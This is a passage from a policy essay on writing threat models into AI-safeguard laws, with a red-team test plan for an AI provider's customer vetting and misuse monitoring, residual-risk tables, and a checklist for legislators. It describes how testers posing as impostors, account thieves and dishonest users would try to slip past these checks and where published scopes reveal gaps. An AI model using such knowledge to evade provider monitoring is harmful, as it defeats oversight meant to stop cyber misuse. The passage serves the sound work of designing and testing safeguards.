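| Operator | A vetting team that does not report to the sales department. Only the head of security may overrule it, and must report each case to the regulator. |
| Required strength | At most 10 per cent of impostors obtain access. For each target actor, the provider suspends at least 80 per cent of misused accounts within 24 hours. Tests must show both at 95 per cent confidence. |
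| Evidence | A red team chosen by the regulator tests the programme before launch and every six months. The provider publishes the results and a list of what the team did not try. |
| Triggers for revision | A serious case of misuse, a more capable model, a doubling of customers, or the failure of any assumption. The clause expires after two years unless the regulator renews it. |

The assumption about monitoring deserves attention because some customers don't want a provider to keep their data. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may limit access to its more permissive models where it can't see how customers use them, for instance on other companies' platforms. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how Anthropic has tried to avoid choosing between privacy and monitoring, with a system that keeps no customer data but still monitors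 automatically for misuse. Such a system could satisfy the clause if a red team found that it worked.

In the first of the test plan's two stages, 30 pairs of testers each spend a month and up to $20,000 on a false application. If the provider rejects all 30, the true success rate is probably below 9.5 per cent, and the provider passes. If one gets through, the rate could be about 15 per cent, and the provider fails. This stage costs up to $600,000 and takes 60 person-months of work. The clause leaves out richer criminals because a test against a gang with $1 million would cost up to $30 million at the same sample size.

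In the second stage, the organiser gives testers working accounts so they don't have to break in. Thirty testers behave like impostors, 30 like account thieves and 30 like dishonest users. They attack dummy companies set up by the organiser, and the provider's monitoring staff don't know which accounts are involved. The provider may miss at most two accounts in each group of 30.

The tests should cover more than finding flaws. Anthropic (2026) studied misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026 and concluded that the danger was greater across a whole attack than in writing exploits alone. Some testers should therefore start with a flaw they already know and use the model to move through a victim's network.

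Running 30 tests in total, ten for each actor, and allowing two misses overall would be cheaper, but the provider could then pass while overlooking half of the dishonest users. Both misses might involve these users, who already have a normal history of security work and are probably the hardest to spot. Two misses in ten are consistent with a true miss rate of about 50 per cent.

Even a programme that passes leaves some risk, which the provider can estimate. Suppose that each year brings 40 false applications, ten stolen accounts and six dishonest users:

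| | Attempts | Accounts misused, at most | Still active after 24 hours, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors | 40 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Account thieves | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Dishonest users | 6 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Total | 56 | 20 | 4 |

The last two columns use the worst rates the clause allows, so a good programme would do better. The number of attempts is a guess. The table counts applications, not people, because an impostor who can make seven applications with fresh identities has roughly an even chance of getting in at least once.

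The 16 accounts that the provider closes within a day are a risk too. The partners in Anthropic's programme together found over 1,000 verified flaws a day on average, so a skilled criminal might find a useful one long before the deadline. A legislator who sees this figure might shorten the deadline or limit how much unfamiliar software an account can examine in its first weeks. The original clause gave no reason to consider either change.

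### Objections to a published scope

Publishing the scope of a safeguard shows attackers where it is weak. A criminal who reads that a programme has not been tested against budgets over $20,000 knows to spend more. Publication probably gives the strongest actors little extra help, because an intelligence service, for example, already knows that it can set up a front company.

The downside of publishing also depends on how much detail the provider includes. It can name the actors and the required strength while keeping its detection methods secret. Under the EU code, providers give the AI Office the full report on a model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. If a test finds a weakness that the provider can fix within weeks, delaying publication of that result makes sense. Keeping it secret permanently is harder to justify, because customers, legislators and independent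 experts would not learn about the weakness either. Critics could dispute Anthropic's definition of an insider only because the company had published it.

A second objection is that a company can use exclusions as loopholes, moving an inconvenient actor out of scope instead of improving its security. Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders in the same month that it first released a model under the standard. It gave a reason and recorded the change, but it made the decision itself.

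Failing to state who is excluded can be worse. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The company did not notice the gap for most of a year, and later downgraded the assessment it had published in February. If a rule had required Anthropic to list every group using its models without classifiers and check the list against its records, the company might have found the gap much sooner.

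To make exclusions harder to abuse, legislators should require each one to have a reason that someone could prove wrong, another body that accepts responsibility for the excluded actor, and an expiry date. A company should need outside approval to add an exclusion. In the worked example, the exclusion of intelligence services would lapse if the national cyber security agency refused that responsibility.

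The third objection, a political one, is that a vague clause lets legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. One may worry about terrorists and another about the AI companies, and a list of target actors could split them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends something similar, which he calls "incompletely theorized agreements". People who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case, and Sunstein thinks this helps a divided society function and lets people who lose an argument keep their dignity.

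Sunstein mainly defends agreement on a specific outcome without agreement on the theory behind it. Legislators can write a threat model this way, agreeing that a safeguard must stop impostors with $20,000 without agreeing whether terrorism or corporate power is the greater danger. If they agree only on an abstraction such as "malicious actors", they leave the outcome undecided, and the company that has to comply will often be the one to decide it later.

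A coalition may be unable to agree on how to treat an actor, especially its own government. It can then list the actor as undecided, say who will decide, and set a deadline. This stops supporters from claiming that the bill already deals with the problem. A statute can also name the actors and let a regulator set the numbers, since the regulator can change them more quickly as models improve.

### A checklist for someone else's proposal

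These questions assume the reader has only the proposal's text and any published tests. The first question matters most because the others are hard to answer without it.

1. Which sentence says whom the safeguard must stop? If there is none, write one and ask the sponsor whether it is right.
2. Whom does the proposal leave out, why, and who has agreed to deal with them?
3. Do the labels work for awkward cases, such as a contractor, a cloud provider's technician or a customer's former employee?
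4. Could a target actor overrule, dismiss or stop paying the people who run the safeguard?
5. What test result would count as failure, and who would announce it?
6. How many of the test attempts matched the target's skill, time, money and access?
7. How much harm would remain if the safeguard worked exactly as required?
8. Does the design show any of the warning signs found in earlier failures, such as an easy way round or a measure of success that counts only people who comply?
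9. What would force someone to revise the proposal, and who can add an exclusion in the meantime?
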